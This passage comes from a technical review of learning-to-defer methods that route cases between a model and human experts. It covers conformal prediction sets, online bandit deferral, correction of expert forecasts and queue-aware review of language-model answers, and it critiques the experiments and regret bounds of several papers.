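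The remaining choice is α, with lower values producing larger sets and more deferrals. Bary and colleagues choose the value that gives the whole system the highest accuracy on a separate sample with expert labels. They use the same sample to choose among three ways of building the sets. The first is the recipe above. The second adds classes, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold, and the third is a variant of the second that penalises large sets.

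### No comparison between expert and model

The rule uses the classifier's uncertainty to decide whether to defer, then chooses the best expert, without comparing that expert with the classifier on the case at hand. With two possible answers and a cut-off of 0.20, the rule defers whenever the classifier is no more than 80% sure, so it has the same weakness as any rule based on confidence alone. For example, if the classifier is 85% sure and the expert is right 98% of the time, the system keeps the case and loses 13 points of accuracy.

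Tuning α corrects for this only on average, because the system applies one value of α to every image. In September 2025, Bary and colleagues reported experiments on two collections of photographs with human answers. On CIFAR10-H, where the best people were more accurate than the classifiers, the tuned system with a ResNet-18 classifier deferred about three quarters of the images. On ImageNet16-H, the same kind of classifier was more accurate than the best people, and the system deferred between 7 and 12 images out of 200. Tuning therefore adjusts how often the system defers according to whether the people or the classifier are more accurate overall.

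The same table could also be used to estimate e(x) directly, by weighting an expert's accuracy on each class by the probability of that class, as the first section described. For the first picture, this gives 86% for B and 74% for A, against 55% for the classifier, so B is still the right choice. Now take a picture with probabilities of 0.75 for dog, 0.22 for horse and 0.03 for cat. The set is {dog, horse}, and the rule scores A 17.5 points above B because it counts the two classes equally. The weighted estimates are much closer, at 80% for A and 79% for B, with the classifier at 75%. The choice of expert therefore hardly matters, and with a fee of 0.10 the picture should stay with the classifier, because even A would add only 5 points of accuracy.

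Unlike conformal prediction, the weighted estimate depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. But someone who tunes α for accuracy is no longer setting it to the miss rate they want, so conformal prediction's guarantee is a weak reason to prefer its sets.

Better sets would not fix this either. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to produce more one-class sets at the same coverage. Under this rule, that would mean fewer deferrals, which helps only if the classifier was the better choice on the cases no longer deferred. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* starts from a rejector that does estimate the classifier's and the expert's chances of success on each case. It applies conformal prediction to the rejector's own output to identify cases where the choice to defer is uncertain.

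### Accuracy and workload with human answers

CIFAR-10H has 511,400 answers from online workers about 10,000 images, according to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). In the September experiments, the system could choose among these workers for each of 9,000 images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 with the third type of prediction set. The methods in the three middle rows all use prediction sets to decide when to defer, but differ in which workers they ask.

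| Who answers deferred images | Accuracy | Images deferred | Most sent to one worker | Average per worker used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (classifier alone) | 93.08% | 0 | 0 | – |
| A random worker | 96.77% | 2,206 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| The most accurate worker overall | 98.99% | 8,314 | 174 | 48.6 |
| The best worker on the classes in the set | 99.42% | 6,938 | 77 | 5.5 |
| The most accurate worker, for every image | 98.95% | 9,000 | 184 | 49.0 |

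Choosing by class spread the work much more evenly. Roughly 1,270 workers received images (the number of deferrals divided by the average load), compared with about 170 when the system asked whoever was most accurate overall. Different sets favour different people, so the load spreads without any explicit limit. Still, one worker got 77 images when the average was between five and six, and the rule, unlike DeCCaF, does not account for workers' capacity.

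The total workload was also hard to predict. With another network, VGG, the number of deferred images averaged 5,645, with a standard deviation of 1,910 across data splits. The best values of α were around 0.01. If the 1,000 images not used for testing served for calibration, the threshold at α = 0.01 depends on about the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual images can change it a lot.

The accuracy figures are probably too high, because these experiments assumed perfect knowledge of the workers. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) reports that each worker labelled 200 images, 20 from each class. The tables seem to have used all 200, including the worker's answer to the test image. If a worker's table shows 20 out of 20 for both cats and dogs, and the test image is one of those 40, that worker must have labelled it correctly. With about fifty workers per image, there would often be such a worker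 to choose.

Bary and colleagues also tried smaller tables and found that the rule's accuracy fell as the tables shrank. At around 15 answers per class, the rule was less accurate than a system that sent everything to the most accurate worker. That system relied on perfect hindsight to identify the worker, so it was not a realistic competitor at that table size. Still, the result suggests that the rule's lead of about half a point in the main experiment depended on more information than a real system would have.

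Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use similar tables to choose a group of experts. Every expert gives a first answer. The system drops the experts whose answer is outside the prediction set, picks the class that the remaining answers best support, and keeps the experts whose answers make that class likely. These experts then choose again, only from the classes in the set, and the system takes the majority answer.

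Restricting an expert's choice to a set of classes removes some errors. In the invented table, expert B recognises 18 of 20 cats and calls one of the other two a horse. If horse is not an option, B's accuracy on cats becomes 18 out of 19, or about 95%. However, if the set leaves out the true class, every expert will be wrong. Paat and Shen therefore set α close to zero. With 1,000 calibration images they used 0.001, which makes the highest score the threshold, and with one network the sets averaged 3.75 of the ten classes.

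With five experts on CIFAR-10H, the group was right 98.48% of the time, compared with 95.24% for one expert and 92.70% for their ResNet classifier. A simpler earlier method for combining five people with the same classifier reached 97.23%. But Paat and Shen used the tables to simulate the experts' restricted choices, and they assumed that the experts err independently, which they acknowledge may not hold. Every expert must also answer for every image before the method selects any of them, so it saves no expert time.

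### Comparison with learned deferral

In a later version of their paper, Bary and colleagues compared the table rule with systems trained using the multi-expert losses described earlier. The strongest came from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. Besides CIFAR10-H, they used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes. These are the results with ResNet-18:

| Data | Table rule | Best learned system | Labels per expert, table rule | Labels per expert, learned system |
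|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H | 99.22% | 99.62% | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| HAM10000 | 89.58% | 89.15% | 840 | 8,000 |

On CIFAR10-H, the table rule came within half a percentage point of the learned system's accuracy with 3% as many expert labels. At ten seconds per label, each expert would work for about four hours instead of 139. But the table rule made about twice as many errors, 78 per 10,000 images compared with 38, so the extra labels may well be worth collecting when errors have serious consequences. On the skin lesions, the table rule was slightly ahead. The outcome depends on the classifier, and the table rule lost to learned deferral when VGG replaced ResNet-18.

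On HAM10000, Bary and colleagues used 20 labels per class, or 140 per expert, for the table and another 700 to choose α and the type of prediction set. On CIFAR10-H, they used 80 per class, or 800 per expert, for the table and the same 700 for tuning. They chose these numbers by adding labels until accuracy stopped improving. An expert who joins the team later would need only the 140 or 800 labels for a table, provided the old value of α still works for the new team.

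To find out how many labels a learned system needs, Bary and colleagues also trained the learned systems on fewer than the 50,000 labels used in the comparison. On CIFAR10-H, learned deferral began to reliably beat the table rule at somewhere between 11,400 and 17,700 labels per expert with pre-training, and between 17,200 and 25,900 without it. With fewer labels, the table rule is at least competitive.

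The paper's abstract reports using up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert. That figure matches a comparison of 1,500 labels with 17,200, the lower end of the range without pre-training. Compared with 11,400, the lower end with pre-training, the reduction is about 87%. The second figure seems fairer because the table rule also starts from a trained classifier. Both figures use the number of labels at which learned deferral reliably outperforms the table rule, and it presumably takes fewer labels to match it.

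Training was also about a hundred times faster, which matters if the team or the classifier changes often. This flexibility may be the strongest argument for the table rule. A company that replaces an analyst every month could hardly collect 11,400 labels from each new one, however much they would improve accuracy.

Other learned methods, including the imputation described in the previous section, might narrow the gap in labels. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) trains deferral systems by querying only some of the experts on each example, and reports using far fewer queries without losing accuracy. This method was not among the baselines.

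### Differences within a class

The experiments leave little room for learned deferral to benefit from its main advantage, which is that it can learn from anything in the input. The table has one accuracy for each class, so a given expert has the same estimated accuracy on every cat. If groups A and B in the two-group example belonged to the same class, the table would list 75% for both and the rule could not distinguish them.

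Real images of the same class differ in how hard they are to identify. *Human-in-the-loop* shows a CIFAR-10H picture of a deer that the annotators could not identify, and their answers were scattered over many classes. It also shows a frog that two people called a horse or a deer. Even an expert who recognises nearly every deer will probably misidentify the first picture.

Bary and colleagues had human answers only for the 10,000 test images, so for CIFAR-10's training images they drew each expert's answers at random from that expert's confusion rates for the class. The unrecognisable deer would then get a right answer as often as any other deer. These answers contain no information about the expert beyond the table, so a system trained on 50,000 of them could learn the table more precisely, but not how the expert's accuracy differs between images of the same class. With real answers, learned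 deferral might have overtaken the table rule sooner. The 800 answers per expert in the tables also can't all come from one worker, because each worker gave only 200, so Bary and colleagues must have generated them or pooled several people's answers.

The experts for HAM10000 were also synthetic, simulated with the method that *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* introduced. The 0.43-point lead on skin lesions is therefore not evidence about dermatologists.

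Bary and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes an expert is equally skilled across a class. They give the example of hate speech, where an expert's accuracy may depend on a tweet's dialect. They argue that their good results suggest such differences may not matter much in many applications. That is hard to conclude from data without such differences, or from the September experiments, where the tables probably included the answers being tested.

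The limitation is most severe for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a purchase is fraudulent or a patient has cancer. In the fraud case, the only set with more than one class is {fraud, legitimate}, so the same expert always has the best record. The rule would send every deferred purchase to that analyst, even if a colleague were much better at spotting stolen cards. It can match experts to cases only when there are enough classes for the sets to differ.

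Estimates from small tables are also noisy. If an expert answers 20 examples of a class and is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. Averaging over the classes in a set reduces the error somewhat. Suppose one expert is right 85% of the time on both classes in a set and another is right 75% of the time. With 20 labels per class, the weaker expert would have the higher estimated accuracy roughly 13% of the time. With the 80 labels per class used for CIFAR10-H, this would happen about 1% of the time.

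The number of labels needed grows with the number of classes. At 20 per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 20,000 labels from every expert, more than learned deferral needed to win in some of the CIFAR10-H comparisons. Even with only two classes, an expert has to review many cases if one class is rare. About 1.1% of the bank applications used to test DeCCaF were fraudulent, so an analyst would have to review around 1,800 random applications to see 20 frauds. A bank could avoid this by picking past cases whose outcome it already knows, but then the analysts would see far more fraud than usual and might judge the cases differently.

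## Learning only from the cases sent to experts

A new expert in Bary and colleagues' system labels between 140 and 800 old examples before taking any cases. Some organisations have no suitable examples, or can't spare their experts' time to label them. A system for these organisations has to start with no record of its experts and learn from the cases it sends them. Each deferral then settles a case and supplies information for later decisions. A system that doesn't account for the value of this information may never collect it. In the two-group example, the system that starts from the expert's average accuracy never defers, so it learns nothing more about the expert.

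### Regret and exploration

The usual measure for such a system is its regret, which is the total cost of its decisions minus the total cost of the best rule's decisions. For a run of T cases,

R_T = E[ Σ_t (cost of the system's decision on case t) − Σ_t (cost of the best rule's decision on case t) ]

Excess error is an average per case for a finished rule. Regret is a total over the whole run, so it includes the mistakes the system makes while learning. Regret grows in proportion to T if the system settles on a bad rule, but more slowly than T if it finds the best rule, in which case the average regret per case falls towards zero.

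In the two-group example, the best rule is right on 87.5% of cases and never deferring is right on 80%, so a system that never defers has a regret of 750 errors over 10,000 cases. Another system could send the first 20 cases from each group to the expert, find out the true answers, and then use whichever of the expert and the model looks more accurate in that group. The 20 cases from group B would add 5 errors, because the expert is 25 percentage points worse than the model there. The small chance that 20 answers give the wrong impression of the expert would add about 18 more on average, for a total regret of about 23 errors.

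Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn about it. Here, it caused 5 errors. More exploration would be worthwhile in a longer run, because those 18 errors would increase with the number of cases, while the 5 from exploration would not.

Theorems about regret usually bound how fast it can grow. If regret over T cases grows like √T, quadrupling the number of cases doubles the total and halves the average per case. If it grows like T^(2/3), halving the average takes eight times as many cases. If it grows like log T, each doubling of T adds only a fixed amount to the total.

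### What the system finds out after each decision

Three papers from 2026 make different assumptions about the feedback the system gets, which affects how much it can learn. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system is told only whether its chosen action was right. If the model answers "sport" and is wrong, the system doesn't learn the right answer, or whether an expert would have known it. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they played.

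A weather forecaster learns more, because the day's temperature becomes known no matter who made the forecast. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) covers this situation, in which the system always learns the outcome but sees an expert's forecast only if it pays for it.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers questions, and the answers that go straight to the user are never checked. The system gets a true label only by sending a question to an expert, and the question may have to wait in a queue.

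| | If the model answers | If the system asks an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Whether the model was right | Whether that expert was right, and the cost |
| Montreuil and colleagues | The true outcome | The true outcome and that expert's answer |
| Saketos and colleagues | Nothing | The true label, once the review is finished |

The online merchant described earlier does not fit any of these exactly, because what it finds out depends on whether it approved the purchase, not on who made the decision.

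The systems also differ in what they must learn. Dang and colleagues' system has to learn about both the model and the experts. Montreuil and colleagues' system can always measure the model's loss, so the experts are harder to learn about. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so e(x) is 1 for every input and only the model's accuracy is left to learn.

### Feedback only on the chosen action

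In Dang and colleagues' method, the options are all the possible labels plus the experts who are available at the time. Each option has a score, which is a linear function of the input. For each case, the system goes through these steps:

1. With probability 1 − γ, choose the option with the highest score. With probability γ, choose one of the options at random.
2. Observe whether the choice was right and, if it was an expert, what it cost.
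3. Divide this feedback by the probability of having made that choice.
4. Use the result to adjust the scores, with a small step that reduces a surrogate loss.

γ is the exploration rate. Dividing by the probability works like the weights for purchased expert answers. With four labels, three experts and γ = 10%, each option other than the favourite has a 1.4% chance of being chosen, so feedback on it gets a weight of 70. A smaller γ would waste fewer cases on random choices but make the estimates noisier.

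As a compromise, the method sets γ to t^(−1/3) for the t-th case, capped at one half. The rate is 10% at the 1,000th case and 2.2% at the 100,000th. Over 50,000 cases, the system makes about 2,030 choices at random, or 4% of the total.

Experts can come and go during the run. The surrogate loss requires the scores of the available options to add up to zero, so the method subtracts the average of these scores from each one. This doesn't change the ranking of the available options, and the scores of absent experts stay as they were until those experts return.

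Dang and colleagues prove that the expected regret against the best fixed linear rule grows at most like T^(2/3). The bound also grows like N^(3/2), where N is the total number of labels and experts, so going from 7 options to 28 would make it eight times as large. The experts' accuracy may change during the run, but the comparison rule stays fixed. If the inputs do not reflect the change, that rule may do badly, and low regret would then not show that the learner does well.

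The theorem also assumes that one linear rule achieves the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case. This is a strong assumption. With seven options, the ideal scores are generally 6 for the best option and −1 for each of the others, and a linear function of the input will seldom take only those two values.

A second theorem improves the rate to √T, but its main condition excludes any problem where deferral is useful. If each label's score is its probability and each expert's score is 1 minus the expected cost of asking, the condition requires the best option to have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99.55% when T is 50,000. The labels' probabilities add up to 1, so even a perfect expert who charges nothing could have at most half the total. The condition can therefore hold only if a label is the best choice and every available expert is almost always wrong or costs nearly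 as much as an error. Dang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that their experiments satisfy it.

One of those experiments used 100,000 news articles in four classes. Three simulated experts each knew two classes and guessed on the others, and the classes each expert knew changed during the run. The system's accuracy rose despite these changes, and the experts were usually right on the articles it sent them. The version tested used a different step size from the one in the theorems and explored more, making about 6% of its choices at random.

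The other real data came from CIFAR-10H. Dang and colleagues combined the human answers into three experts and added errors, so that each expert did well on only four of the ten classes and had an overall accuracy of about 44%. They also added noise to the pictures to make them harder for the classifier. The learned system was right 65.19% of the time, compared with 61.45% for a rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 50%. Choosing an expert at random is a weak alternative when each knows different classes, so the comparison doesn't show much about how well the system learns.

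The average losses, 0.3953 for the learned system and 0.4133 for the simple rule, are hard to reconcile with these accuracies. If the fee is scaled as the paper describes, a system that is right 65.19% of the time can have an average loss of at most about 0.379. Both losses would fit an unscaled fee of 0.05 if the learned system deferred on about 94% of the pictures and the simple rule on about 56%.

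### An expert's loss before and after correction

All the methods so far either use an expert's answer unchanged or combine it with other answers. But an expert whose errors are predictable can be useful even if the answers are poor. On a yes-or-no question, for example, an expert who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. Montreuil and colleagues use this idea in a system that forecasts numbers.

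Suppose a weather service's forecasts are 3 degrees too warm on average, with random errors of variance 1. The loss is the squared error, and each forecast costs 1. The system's own model has an average loss of 4.

| Forecast | Average loss | Loss plus fee |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 4 | 4 |
| The expert's, unchanged | 3² + 1 = 10 | 11 |
| The expert's, minus 1 degree | 2² + 1 = 5 | 6 |
| The expert's, minus 3 degrees | 0² + 1 = 1 | 2 |

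The raw forecast is not worth buying, but the corrected one halves the total cost. A system that has to use the expert's answer unchanged should never buy the forecast, even if it knows the expert's error rate perfectly.

The distinction also matters during learning, as the third row shows. After a few purchases, the system might have learned to subtract only 1 degree. The observed cost of using the expert is then 6, still above the model's 4. If the system took this as the true cost, it would stop buying forecasts, get no more data on the expert's errors, and never learn to subtract the other 2 degrees. Of the loss of 5 in that row, 4 comes from the incomplete correction and 1 would remain after the best correction. The system should count only the remaining part of the loss when deciding whether the expert is worth using in the long run.

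The final forecast is

M + Δ(M − h)

where h is the model's forecast, M is the expert's, and Δ is the correction. The system has to fix the function Δ before it buys M. Because Δ depends on how far the two forecasts differ, it can do more than remove a constant error. For example, it can shrink forecasts that are too extreme. In the experiments, Δ was a cubic polynomial, which has four coefficients, and these could vary with public information such as the season.

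The method, Response-Aware UCB, works in three steps. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a family of methods that score each uncertain option by the best value consistent with the data.

1. Learn the corrections. The system fits one correction to each expert's own purchased answers and another to the answers of all the experts together. It mixes the two, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. The shared correction mainly helps with new experts.
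2. Estimate the losses. The system estimates the model's loss from every case and the experts' corrected losses from the purchases. Purchases made when an expert's loss was very uncertain get less weight, so that early losses from an unfinished correction cannot distort the estimate too much.
3. Decide. For each expert, the system calculates

estimated loss of the model − estimated corrected loss of the expert − fee + bonus

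The system buys from the expert with the highest value, if that value is positive. The bonus is larger when the expert's corrected loss is more uncertain. In the example, an early estimate of 5 for the corrected loss gives 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 before the bonus is added, so the system keeps buying as long as the bonus is more than 2. The model needs no bonus because its loss becomes known after every case.

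The system can't determine how much of an observed loss comes from an unfinished correction. But Montreuil and colleagues prove that this part, summed over all purchases, grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases, and they use this limit to set the size of the bonus. With high probability, regret then grows at most like √T · log(T + 1). Regret is measured against a rule that knows all the probabilities and uses the best correction of the same polynomial form but, like the system, must choose before seeing the expert's answer.

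If correction reduces the loss by a fixed amount per case on average, the total reduction grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds this regret. The system then does better than any rule that uses the experts' answers unchanged.

The proof assumes that the errors and the differences between forecasts have known bounds. It also assumes that, for each expert, a single linear model gives the best correction coefficients in every situation, and that the losses are linear in the available information. Finally, it assumes that buying a forecast does not change the outcome, which is reasonable for the weather but not for an analyst's decision to reject a purchase.

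Montreuil and colleagues tested the system on four data streams and compared it with seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. The table gives the average cost, including fees.

| Data | Response-Aware UCB | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
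| Delhi weather | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

The Melbourne experts were simulated sensors, and those for Jena and Delhi were trained models. The system requested a forecast for every test case in Jena and Delhi, so those results measure the benefit of choosing and correcting experts, but not of deciding when to ask.

Another test on the Jena data varied the fee, with separate tuning for each fee. At the normal fee of about 0.17, Response-Aware UCB bought forecasts for 96% of cases and had a cost of 3.711. At 50 times that fee, it bought almost none and had a cost of 4.174. Three of the other methods all had a cost of 4.182 at the higher fee, probably because they never bought a forecast. If so, 4.182 is the cost of never buying, and at the normal fee Response-Aware UCB reduced it by 0.47 per case, compared with 0.16 for the best method without correction.

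Most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the answers, not from the special treatment of unfinished corrections. When Montreuil and colleagues gave the same correction method to a simpler system that weighted all purchases equally, it matched Response-Aware UCB on three of the four streams and did worse only on the Delhi data. They also chose the size of the bonus using validation data instead of taking the value from the theorem, so the guarantee does not cover the tested systems.

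### Reviews that wait in a queue

Saketos and colleagues study a language model whose answers come with a confidence level. In their experiments, the model answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the number of answers that matched the most common one. High agreement does not guarantee the answer is right, so the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level.

If experts review cases immediately, and an error adds 1 to the loss while a review adds 0.25, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. With a queue, each waiting case also adds a holding cost, so the effective loss from a review rises with the length of the queue. DeCCaF's planner instead set a fixed limit on each analyst's workload for a whole batch.

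In the main experiments, one question arrived per round, the expert finished a review in 35% of rounds, and each waiting case added a penalty of 0.03 per round. A question sent to an empty queue waits for an average of 1.9 further rounds, which adds about 0.06 to the penalty for its review. In the last round, the system should therefore defer if the model's accuracy is below 69%. With four questions waiting, the delay adds 0.40 and the threshold falls to 35%. Earlier in the run, a longer queue also raises the penalty for later reviews, so the thresholds also have to account for future questions. Saketos and colleagues calculate the thresholds by working backwards from the end of the run, and prove that none is higher than 69%, the threshold for an empty queue in the last round.

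Their algorithm, KL-PBD, does this with cautious estimates of the model's accuracy. It defers a case if the estimate for the current confidence level is below the threshold for the current queue. When an expert finishes a review, the algorithm updates the estimate for that level.

### How an average can cut off its own correction

Using the plain average, the share of reviewed answers that were right, can make the system stop deferring too early. Suppose that service is immediate and a review adds a loss of 0.2, so the threshold is 80%. At one confidence level, the model is right only 70% of the time, so the system should defer every case. The first review has a 70% chance of finding a correct answer. If it does, the average is 100%, and the system accepts every later answer at this level, because without reviews it gets no new labels that could lower the average. Each accepted answer has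 an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a review. Over 50,000 cases, the extra loss equals that of 5,000 errors.

A system that waited for 20 reviews before using the average would still have a 24% chance of finding at least 16 correct answers and making the same mistake. It would then stop collecting the labels that could correct the average. An average that is too low does much less harm, because the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct it.

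KL-PBD replaces the average with a lower bound. After n reviews with a share p of correct answers, the bound is the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

n · kl(p, q) ≤ log T + log log T

where

kl(p, q) = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes. If the true accuracy were q, the chance of seeing a share of p or higher would be at most exp(−n · kl(p, q)). For a run of 50,000 cases, the right-hand side of the condition is 13.2, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 540,000. The algorithm assumes the model has the lowest accuracy that would make the review results more likely than that.

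After one review with a correct answer, the bound is practically zero. Even if every answer is correct, the system needs 60 reviews before the bound reaches 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time has less than one chance in a billion of getting 60 right in a row. Until the bound passes the threshold, the system keeps deferring, so it keeps receiving labels that can correct a lucky start.

KL-PBD uses pessimistic estimates of the model's performance, while Response-Aware UCB uses optimistic estimates of the experts'. Both tend to ask an expert when there is little evidence, because asking provides the missing information.

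### What the pessimistic bound costs

The same caution is expensive when the model is good. Keep the run of 50,000 cases, the immediate service and the review cost of 0.2. If the model gets 18 of the first 20 answers right, the average is 90%, but the lower bound is only about 35%. If the observed share stays at 90%, the bound reaches 80% when

n = 13.2 / kl(0.9, 0.8) = 13.2 / 0.0367 ≈ 360

So the system needs about 360 reviews before it accepts the model's answers. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, accepting an answer has an expected loss of 0.1, and the loss from a review is 0.1 higher. The 360 reviews therefore add a loss equal to 36 errors, compared with accepting every answer from the start. For comparison, a model with this accuracy makes about 5,000 errors in 50,000 cases.

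The price depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold. These figures assume that the observed share equals the true accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Reviews before acceptance | Extra cost per review | Total extra cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 | 0.19 | 14 |
| 90% | 360 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 85% | 1,580 | 0.05 | 79 |
| 81% | 41,700 | 0.01 | 417 |

At 81%, the system requests unnecessary reviews for most of the run. Each one wastes little, but the total waste is more than ten times as high as at 90%. If there are several confidence levels, the system incurs this waste separately at each one, because reviews at one level provide no information about the others.

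Saketos and colleagues prove two upper limits on the regret of KL-PBD. With K confidence levels, and accuracies at least γ away from every threshold, regret grows no faster than K · log(T) / γ. Without this gap, it grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Waiting for reviews adds little to these limits, since the number of unlabelled cases can never exceed the capacity of the queue. The proofs are harder than the immediate-service example suggests, because the cautious estimates also affect the forecast of future congestion. If the system underestimates the model's accuracy, it may forecast many later reviews and save room in the queue by accepting an answer it should have deferred.

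The limits are also numerically loose. In the example with 90% accuracy, no waiting cost and room for one case in the queue, the actual cost was 36, but the formula with γ gives a limit of about 1,270 errors and the formula without it gives about 2,460.

### Why some of this cost is unavoidable

If we knew in advance that the model was right 90% of the time, the system could accept every answer and have no regret. But if the accuracy were really 70%, accepting every answer would lead to a regret of 5,000 errors. A useful method has to work for any accuracy, so it needs enough reviews to distinguish a model just above the threshold from one just below it.

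Saketos and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They consider every method whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the model's accuracies are. If service is immediate, each confidence level with an accuracy h above the threshold τ must contribute regret of at least

(h − τ) / kl(h, τ) · log T

in the limit of long runs, with errors costing 1. The formula has the same form as the calculation of 360 reviews. The numerator is the extra cost of each review, and log T / kl(h, τ) is the number of reviews it takes to rule out an accuracy below the threshold.

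In the example, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.0367 × 10.8, or about 29.5 errors, compared with 36 for KL-PBD. The difference comes from the log log T in the algorithm's bound, which becomes less important as T grows. With immediate service, KL-PBD matches the lower bound exactly in the limit, so no other method of this kind can do better in the long run. But the lower bound guarantees nothing for a run of 50,000 cases, and a less cautious method could have lower regret there.

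A second lower bound applies to any method and any length of run. With immediate service, for every method there is some set of accuracies that produces an expected regret of at least

(1/12) · min(τ, 1 − τ) · Σ_j √(ω_j · T)

where ω_j is the share of cases at level j, provided that each level has at least one expected case. For one level, a threshold of 80% and 50,000 cases, this is 0.2 × 224 / 12, or 3.7 errors. With 21 equally common levels, it is 17. These numbers are small, but they grow at the same rate as the upper limit of √(KT), so a better algorithm could improve the constants and logarithmic factors but not the worst-case rate.

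### Tests with language models

Saketos and colleagues tested the method with small Qwen language models on mathematics problems from GSM8K and NuminaMath and medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Each error counted as a loss of 1 and each review as a loss of 0.25. The queue held up to eight questions. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions with the largest model, Qwen3-4B.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
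|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Cautious bound, queue ignored | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

The plain average did worse than KL-PBD on all three, and its results depended heavily on luck. With a smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. Runs that deferred less tended to have higher regret, as one would expect if early overestimates had stopped the reviews.

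Learning from the reviews did not always lower regret. On NuminaMath, a rule that ignored the reviews and used the agreement between the model's answers as its estimate of the model's accuracy had about half the regret of KL-PBD. Its regret was still lower after 200,000 questions, at 465 against 545, but was growing in proportion to the number of questions, while that of KL-PBD was levelling off. On MedMCQA the same rule failed badly, because the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. An organisation that doesn't know how well agreement reflects its model's accuracy has a good reason to pay for the reviews.

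KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and data. The proofs described above are for the original KL-PBD, which seems more cautious than necessary on these questions.

In a test with 50,000 medical questions, ignoring the queue was harmless only when experts finished every review at once. In that case, KL-PBD+ and a version that ignored the queue both had a regret of 42. When experts finished a review in only a fifth of the rounds, KL-PBD+ had a regret of 36, while the version that ignored the queue had a regret of 8,605.

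The experts in these tests were the data sets' answer keys, so they were always right, as the theory assumes. With real reviewers, the system would learn how often the model agrees with them, not how often the model is right. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the model is right 83% of the time and the reviewer 95%, and that they err independently. They agree on only 79.7% of questions. With a threshold of 80%, the system would keep sending these questions for review. The true expected loss would be 0.25 per question (0.05 from the reviewer's errors plus 0.20 for the review itself), compared with 0.17 for accepting the model's answers. More reviews would not fix this, because the agreement rate would stay at 79.7%.
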